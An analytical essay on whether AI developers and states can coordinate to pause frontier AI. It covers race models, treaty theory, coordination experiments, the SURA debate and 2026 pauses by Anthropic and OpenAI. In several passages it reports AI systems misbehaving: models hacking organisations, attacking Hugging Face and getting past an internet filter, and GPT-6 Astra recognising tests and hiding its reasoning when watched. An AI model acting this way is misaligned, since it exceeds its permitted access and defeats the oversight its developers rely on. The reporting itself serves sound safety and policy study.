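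A forum post, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, argues that states will race to build superintelligence even if they take extinction seriously. Rivals often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, but the first to reach superintelligence could end the competition for good. The post also argues that nobody can reliably detect cheating, and that the penalty for it would be limited, whereas a state that pauses risks permanent subordination. A commenter replied that cheating is not tempting if even the winner would lose control of the AI and waiting would improve the chance of keeping control. The author accepted that winning would then be a gamble, but said outsiders could not tell whether a paused rival was using its computers for alignment research or for cheating. The commenter seems right about the motive to race, but a state that does not know its rival's motives would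 still need some way to check its behaviour.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which competition can lead developers to neglect safety even though they all want to avoid disaster. The model assumes that *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

1. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
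2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* is hostility, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

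If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if this is more than 1. Teams therefore tend to choose less safety when there are more of them or when they are more hostile to each other.

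Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
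| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to worry only about the team in second place. The leader can be careful if the gap between them is large, but takes risks to stay ahead if it is small.

The results have exceptions. If skill matters much more (*μ* = 4), hostility is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, moving from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

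The model is deliberately simple. Teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, only the winner can cause a disaster, and at maximum hostility a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues changed the last assumption so that a loss of control could be worse than any defeat, and they limited each state to racing or pausing. Together, these changes produce the assurance game.

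### What recent models change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories choose how much compute to spend on making their models more capable. Each improves its odds of commercial leadership by speeding up, but bears only part of the danger it creates for all three. In the paper's main example, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1 percent. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, would reduce the chance only from 75 percent to 53.6 percent.

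These numbers are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. His model also shows that slowing down is not always safer. If the danger comes only from using a capable system, and not from moving to a stronger one, a slower path can mean more months of exposure.

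Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors make each one race harder, as long as the industry's total danger at a given research effort does not depend on their number. But in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms also compete on safety. Competition encourages them to invest more in safety but lowers the profits that pay for it, so overall it can either raise or lower that investment. The model is probably most relevant to faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, because a customer has little reason to pay one company extra to reduce a risk that the whole world shares.

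Firms that can respond to each other over time may restrain themselves without a government. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The result depends on how high the risk then is:

- If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone) and lasting restraint is not.
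- If the risk is moderate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in an assurance game.
- If the risk is high, restraint remains an equilibrium but constant racing does not.

In one moderate-risk example, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races, even though both firms would prefer to slow down together. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. At the same profit rates, restraint becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.5 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and at 0.1 if at nine tenths.

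Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If new AI models stay hidden for a long time before release, a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. At moderate risk, restraint may then last only if the delay is short enough. This is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the two papers consider different kinds of information. In the 2013 race, teams learn how close their rivals are and then make one final choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped holding back, and can respond by racing. For developers trying to sustain an agreement, evidence of compliance is more useful than a detailed ranking of who is ahead.

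Gan's model gives another reason for openness. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated. He acknowledges that in practice laboratories publish late and leave out some research, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Why valuable agreements can stay small

Countries that cannot trust one another to slow down can sign a treaty, but no world government will force them to join or stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied self-enforcing treaties, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that these treaties tend to have few members when cooperation would bring the largest gains, and many when it would add little.

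In a simple version of the argument, each of ten countries can give up 2.5 to restrain itself, which gives all ten a benefit of 1. Schelling's *k*, the size of the smallest group that gains from restraint, is then three. If one of the three leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left is worse off. The agreement is therefore stable with three members. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gets 3 by staying out and would get only 1.5 as a member.

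| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain if all ten took part | Total gain from the stable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 45 | 27 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

When restraint is a small sacrifice relative to its benefits, three countries are willing to continue without the rest, so the others can safely free ride. When it is a large one, almost every country has to take part for any to gain, and each member knows that leaving would end the agreement. But full cooperation is then worth much less. The stable agreement achieves 30 percent of the possible gain in the first row and 90 percent in the last.

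A treaty can attract more countries by asking less of each. Countries are more tempted to leave a treaty that demands more of them, and the remaining members can threaten only punishments they would be willing to carry out. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) compares "narrow but deep" agreements with "broad but shallow" ones and finds that a shallow treaty that includes every country can sometimes achieve more.

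These results assume that the countries are identical, that each additional act of restraint brings the same benefit, and that members can punish an outsider only by giving up their own restraint. In the example, a country always gains 1.5 by staying outside a continuing agreement. If members could instead impose a penalty of more than 1.5 on each outsider, for example by restricting trade, an agreement of all ten would be stable. Members of an AI agreement might be able to impose such a penalty if they controlled the supply of advanced chips. If one or two countries did most of the dangerous development, the countries would be far from identical, and a small agreement might be enough.

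The assumption that benefits rise steadily with total restraint also matters. If everyone knew that a catastrophe would follow unless total restraint reached a certain level, each country's contribution could be essential, and free riding would be much less attractive. The treaty problem would then become an assurance game, in which each country is willing to contribute if it expects enough others to do so.

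### Experiments with weak links and shared targets

Groups can fail even when nobody gains by free riding. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), 107 students played a weakest-link game in seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, every student chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

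In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7. The researchers announced only the lowest number after each round, and from the fourth round on it was 1 in every group. By the tenth round, 72 percent were choosing 1. When the researchers removed the cost of choosing a high number, nearly everybody chose 7. When students played in pairs with the same partner, more than four fifths of the pairs reached 7.

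Small doubts about each player add up to a large doubt about whether everyone in a big group will cooperate. Suppose a student thinks each other player is 95 percent likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others choose 7. With one partner, the chance is 95 percent. With 14 others, it is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 percent, so the student does better by choosing 1. If a safety standard protects nobody unless every developer adopts it, this is a reason to keep the group small or make the standard less burdensome to adopt.

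*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports an experiment in which everybody knew the exact target. Each of thirty groups of six students had to collect €120 over ten rounds, which came to €20 per student if they shared it equally. Every student started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, its members kept what they had left. If it missed, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

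| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of losing their money was 90 percent, students had good reason to contribute. A student in a group that shared the cost equally kept €20, while one in a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep €4. Half the groups still failed, but the ten groups collected an average of about €118, so most of the failures were narrow. When the risk was 10 percent, students could expect to keep €36 by contributing nothing, so their refusal was reasonable. Whether a refusal to contribute is a coordination failure can therefore depend on how high people think the risk is.

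### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when the amount needed is uncertain. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips, ten worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15 from a separate fund. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and announce how much they intended to give.

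Most groups contributed enough when they knew that 150 chips would prevent a loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions collapsed and the loss became almost certain.

The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold was known to be 150 and the group was exactly on target, a student who kept back a €1 chip would cause everyone, including themselves, to lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduced the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the student, who also received the €0.05 payment, but the chip cost €1. For the ten students together, the chip was worth €2. Each student wanted the others to contribute but gained by holding back, so uncertainty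 had turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

On these payoffs, a student has reason to contribute even under some uncertainty, as long as the range is no more than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* and found that behaviour differed sharply between ranges above and below a cutoff like this one.

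Experiments in which students play for a few euros cannot show how likely companies or states are to cooperate. A student risks part of an evening's earnings, while a company might give up billions of dollars and a government might fear for its security. Companies and states also differ greatly in size and power. They have lawyers, inspectors and years in which to negotiate, which could help them do better than the students, but their leaders also answer to shareholders or voters who may not want to make the sacrifice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models, uses an AI race game in which unsafe development is faster but risks only the payoff of the company that chooses it. Such a game can test how willing people are to take risks, but not whether they would prevent a disaster that everyone shares.

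The student experiments are better evidence about causes because the researchers changed one condition at a time, such as the size of the group or knowledge of the threshold, and behaviour changed in the direction expected from the payoffs. Groups failed even though the students understood the rules and every member would have earned more if all had cooperated, so ignorance and differing goals can't be the only causes of failure.

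For AI, the threshold is much less certain than in the experiment. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people could lose control of it, or how much slowing down would be enough. A developer can always hope that its next model is still safe and that its own restraint would make little difference. If the experiment is a good guide, disagreement about when a loss of control would become possible is a bigger obstacle than disagreement about exactly how bad it would be.

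Research that narrows the second question could therefore make agreement easier and models safer. Reliable tests of dangerous capabilities would help most if developers agreed in advance that a particular result meant danger. Agreeing on a target is probably not enough, since the students could also propose targets and still fell short when the real threshold was uncertain. A government could, however, attach a large and certain penalty to crossing a line that everyone can measure, so that each developer would know exactly where the penalty began even if the true danger point remained uncertain.

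## What can one company or country achieve by acting alone?

A company can publish a safety method, test its own models or delay their release without anyone else's agreement. These steps can make its own models safer straight away, but they make the rest of the industry safer only if other companies copy them.

A company can learn a lot about its own models by testing them. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed similar attacks by its Gemini model only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

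A safety test achieves little if the company ignores the result. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes the safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model could tell that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

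### Why cheap safety methods spread and costly ones do not

When a company publishes a method, other companies don't have to pay to invent it, but they still have to pay to use it. Suppose a published filter for dangerous requests costs each developer $1 million a year to run and saves it $3 million in security incidents and lost customers. Each developer then gains by adopting the filter, whatever the others do.

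Now suppose that a six-week delay costs a developer $500 million and reduces the expected damage from accidents by $100 million for each of ten developers. The delay is worth $1 billion to the group, but the developer that delays gets back only $100 million of the $500 million it pays. Even if it publishes a full account of how it organised the delay, its competitors will have no reason to copy it. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers.

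Pressure from recruits, customers and the media can make a moderately costly practice worth adopting. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that while a company has more influence over others when it leads, staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi doubts that this influence justifies staying in the lead, since Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place. thezvi also warns that job applicants may praise Anthropic's practices only to seem a good fit, which would mislead competitors about how much recruits care.

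### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, people who agreed that AI could kill everyone disagreed about whether a careful company should stop building it while others continued. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports a pause that binds everyone. In his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published that March, one speaker keeps proposing a joint pause by the United States and China, and the other keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. His later essay, *Against SURA*, criticises people who do want companies and countries to stop alone.

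Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". On this view, companies that worry about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, and their employees should quit, whatever their role. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on.

Alexander calls a global pause Plan A. He thinks that it probably won't happen, and that much of the hope for a good outcome therefore lies in a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises the fallback in these steps:

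1. The companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that do not.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Careful companies are the most likely to listen to a call to stop. If they stopped now, less careful rivals would overtake them, and they would lose the lead that the third step depends on.

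Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone who might listen stopped. But he thinks moderate versions of SURA would probably help both plans, because people who quit while raising the alarm make others aware of the danger. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the dangerous system anyway.

Whether stopping alone is worthwhile depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rivals. A commenter on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, imagines that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Suppose also that a pause by everyone would raise the chance to 95 percent. Stopping alone is then worthwhile only if it makes a general pause at least 57 percent likely. If the first two chances were instead 30 and 25 percent,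 that threshold would fall to 7 percent.

Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C has a better than 90 percent chance of working. Mowshowitz is unsure, but he can easily see how the chance of disaster could exceed 90 percent.

Buterin's objection would apply even if the careful companies were right about their own abilities, because any developer that considers itself responsible has the same reason to speed up. If they all follow the plan, they end up racing each other. He argues that the plan is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls to win.

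*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. His second choice, after a global pause, is a pause among the careful companies, though he accepts that they may fail to arrange one. But he does not think the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

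Pace replies by comparing the situation to a government that learns that drug cartels are planning to overthrow it, and that a militia wants to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stopped one group, it would hardly reward the other. The two comparisons differ on whether the careful side's own project endangers everyone. Ukrainian soldiers do not put humanity at risk by continuing to fight, but a careful company that builds superintelligence might. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent, so Pace's comparison seems closer, although it assumes there is a government able to stop both groups.

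### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, one frontier company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It can adapt the definition later if others want to join. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

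The time limit greatly reduces how much a company can lose by slowing down first. Suppose the payoffs in the previous section's assurance game are monthly. Each company gets 4 a month if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 1. The table shows a company's total payoff over a year if its rival joins after two months or never joins.

| The company's choice | Rival joins after two months | Rival never joins | Chance of the rival joining that makes this better than racing |
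|---|---|---|---|
| Race all year | – | 24 | – |
| Pause for two months, then resume if alone | 42 | 22 | Above 10% |
| Pause all year whatever happens | 42 | 12 | Above 40% |

The trial pause is attractive because the company risks 2 to gain 18. The calculation assumes that the company falls no further behind once it resumes work. If better models help to build the next ones, the effect of a lost month compounds, and the company risks more than 2. And if the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma, it gains by racing ahead while the company waits, so the chance that it joins the pause may be close to zero.

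An older objection, made in a discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, is that halting alone gives the least responsible developers an advantage, and that rivals won't believe the halt is real without assurances. Irving's time limit reduces that advantage but gives rivals no more reason to believe the halt.

Irving also denies that conditional deals, in which a company promises to pause if others do, are strictly easier to obtain. Such a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and he thinks companies rarely do that. This is a good reason to doubt that conditional promises are always easier, but a company in a trial pause faces the same ambiguity when it decides whether anyone has followed. A company that makes a conditional promise also gives up nothing until the condition is met, which may matter more to its board than the quality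 of the evidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own systems. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. On 18 August it announced that this pause had lasted two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Rodriguez explains that Astra had proved extremely good at hacking, and that OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

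A second pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. News broke on 28 September that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns.

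A company has selfish reasons to stop when its agents are breaking into other people's computers, since it may face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that a company will stop alone when the danger is visible and falls partly on the company itself. They are weaker evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that is distant or falls mostly on others.

Anthropic presents its delay as a case of the second kind. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic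 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also moved staff to safety and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about 12 to 23 percent of the lead over Chinese companies. The loss may be smaller, since Anthropic can use the spare computers and staff to improve the models it already has.

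Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule: after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that aims to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

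A fourteen-day wait is short even at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart, so if both had advanced the frontier, the wait would have taken up less than a third of that time. The wait still prevents a new model from starting work on its successor as soon as it is finished, and it gives safety researchers a chance to examine the model first.

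These steps followed earlier sacrifices by Anthropic. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said probably gave up much of a lead of several months. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sets a list of such sacrifices beside a critic's list of moves in the other direction, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the removal of a commitment to slow down or stop, even alone, if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Although thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were significant, he suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

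### Can outsiders confirm the delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blog Tech Trenches makes this criticism and notes that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. It raises the same problem with the 14-day rule, which exempts safety and security research. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Amodei's essay does not mention anyone who checks the logs.

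The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's stock market prospectus of 26 October, which already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business. The blog Tech Trenches points out that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and so believes that Anthropic did delay something. It also considers the timing suspicious, because Anthropic presented the delay to the public as safety leadership only after selling its shares.

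Readers of StanislavKrym's post argued about this too. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another answered that Amodei had committed himself so publicly that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third thought that Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for such a small gain. These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against exaggeration, because an employee may not know whether the November date was ever realistic.

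Anthropic's share price also doesn't show how much the delay would hurt the company. ABC News reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors expected little harm. But Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic now lets in could resolve most of these doubts if they could see the training schedule and the records of which research used which model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

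### Did rivals follow?

Showing that one company's pause caused another's would require a rival that changed its plans afterwards and had no other reason to. None of the pauses in 2026 meets this test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and two more models on 9 November. It kept releasing products while its own pretraining was on hold.

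OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it was probably not a reply. In it, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement sets no capability threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. It does not match either the six-week delay or the 14-day rule.

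Anthropic's decision came after OpenAI's pauses, so OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic rather than the reverse. The commenter who estimated the chances of success suggests instead that Anthropic would lose less ground by slowing down because OpenAI had already lost about six weeks to safety problems, and Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. This is a guess, but if it is right, one company's setback can make restraint easier for another even if neither is trying to set an example.

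OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is still the best example of one company matching another. As Amodei notes, the accord on superintelligence that the White House later published recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic had asked others to copy a specific practice that placed little burden on them, but nobody has yet copied a delay.

### A country acting alone

A government can stop the race among its own companies without any foreign agreement. A US rule could slow the five largest frontier developers together, so that none would fall behind the others, though they might still fall behind Chinese developers.

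ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, going by public release dates. The think tank IFP calculates that the American companies' advantage in compute, about 16 to 1, should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. They can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, use techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and steal secrets.

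How much of its lead a country loses by slowing down depends on how it slows down. If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink the gap, though by less than one might expect, because each advance in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one.

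IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how strict such limits could be before the United States lost its lead. If each doubling of the compute advantage is worth the same amount of time, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings of 3.25 months each, so halving American compute would reduce the 13-month lead to 9.75 months. If copying still recovered 6.5 months for China, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25, and cutting American compute by three quarters would eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. On these numbers, that would require either a moderate cut or China gaining less by copying. China could plausibly gain less, since slower American progress would leave less to copy, and Anthropic says that its new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

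Holding back releases leaves some dangers. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and AI agents can escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. A country that uses up part of its lead now has less of it left for a later pause, when the systems may be more dangerous and a few months of safety work may help more.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has ways to manage this risk. The race model by Roussel and colleagues gives thezvi's view limited support. In the model, a state far enough ahead does best by pausing when the harm from losing control is moderately high.

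The economist Robin Hanson argues in *This Time Is Always Different* (Overcoming Bias) that, historically, regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average. He would therefore need concrete reasons to think that AI is unusually dangerous before resisting it. His argument is a fair warning that a country may lose wealth and power by resisting AI. But few of the changes that regions blocked could have killed people everywhere, including in the regions that refused them, so we can learn little from them about the dangers of continuing to develop AI.

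A slowdown by the leading country would also be stronger evidence of sincerity than the company appeals that Beijing dismissed, because the United States would be giving something up. No government has tried this, so nobody knows whether others would follow. China would gain less time by acting alone because American companies are ahead. A Chinese slowdown would delay the most capable models only if it persuaded the United States that it could safely slow down too.

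## How many frontier developers must agree to slow down?

The number of developers that must agree depends mainly on how long the slowdown has to last. A developer nine months behind the leader can undermine a year-long slowdown by catching up, but it doesn't have time to do so in a three-month one.

Suppose five developers, A to E, are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 months behind the frontier, meaning the capability of today's best model. The goal is to hold the frontier, so that nobody trains a more capable model for a certain time. Assume that developers outside the agreement keep working at their usual speed and do not depend on the leaders' models for progress. A developer then has to take part only if its lag is shorter than the hold. Holding the frontier for 3 months requires A, B and C. Holding it for 6 months also requires D, and holding it for a year requires all five.

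The table turns the question around and shows how much time different groups could gain.

| Developers that hold back | First developer to pass the frontier | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D | 4 months |
| A, B, C and D | E | 9 months |
| All five | None | As long as they keep to it |
| A, C, D and E | B | 1 month |

In the last row, four of the five developers hold back but gain no more time than A could gain alone. However many developers take part, they can gain only as much time as the closest outsider lags behind.

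Working more slowly instead of stopping makes the agreement last longer but doesn't increase the delay. If A, B and C worked at half speed, D would need eight months to catch up with A instead of four. A would have made four months' worth of progress in those eight months, so the delay would still be four months. In general, if the participants work at a fraction *s* of their usual speed, an outsider with a lag of *L* months catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, and the delay is always *L*.

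The rule for stopping also affects who is willing to join. Under a common cap, each developer can continue until it reaches today's frontier. In a six-month hold, A would give up six months of progress, B five, C four and D two. If all four instead had to freeze where they were, D would also give up six months, and E, which had not joined, would overtake D after five months. D therefore has good reason to prefer the cap, while A might prefer the freeze because it preserves A's lead over the other participants.

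### How far apart are the real developers?

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are within a few months of one another and usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which fits ChinaTalk's average gap of seven months. On these figures, a three-month hold would need most of the leading American companies to agree, but no Chinese ones. A six-month hold would probably need every leading American company, and a one-year hold would also need the best Chinese companies.

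Three of the five largest developers seem open to slowing down. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, joined Amodei's call for pacing on the day he published it in September. But an agreement among their three companies would gain time only until Google or Meta passed them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. If Google really is level with the leaders, an agreement without it would gain almost no time.

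A six-month hold might also fail without Microsoft, which is outside the usual five companies but may be close enough to catch up. In November, Microsoft reported that the base model of its MAI-2 was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a measure of how well models predict text. OpenAI was already running GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so Microsoft was perhaps four months behind on this measure, or more if OpenAI had finished its base model well before then.

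The leading open-weight models come largely from Chinese companies, so they are about as far behind the frontier as China is. They pose an additional problem because anyone with enough chips can train them further. If E published a model at today's frontier after nine months, keeping the frontier there would require agreement from E and every company able to improve that model.

Neither assumption in the example is quite true. Chinese companies partly keep up by copying American models, so they would probably slow down once there was less to copy. If D's speed halved when the leaders stopped, it would need eight months to reach the frontier, and A, B and C could hold the frontier in place for six months without D's agreement. But followers could also speed up by hiring the leaders' researchers or by using AI to automate more of their own research. If E doubled its speed, it would reach the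 frontier after 4.5 months, and all five would have to agree to hold the frontier for six months.

Release dates can also be misleading, because companies keep their newest models private for a while. In November, OpenAI published scores for an unreleased model that was well ahead of its latest public one. A follower that has matched the best public model may still be months behind the best unreleased one.

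### Pausing when a model fails a test

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an alternative later that year in *Coordinated Pausing*, under which developers would stop only when tests gave them a reason to. The scheme has five steps:

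1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The number of developers that must take part depends on how long the analysis and precautions take. Suppose A's model fails and this work takes three months. B and C would reach the same capability during that time, so they have to pause too, but D and E do not. If the work took a year, all five would have to stop at some point. Nobody knows how long a pause will last when it begins, so a scheme that starts with three developers may turn out to need five.

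The third step, telling rivals about a dangerous capability, lets them prepare for it but also reveals that it is within reach. The developer would reduce this problem by describing the danger without explaining how to produce the capability.

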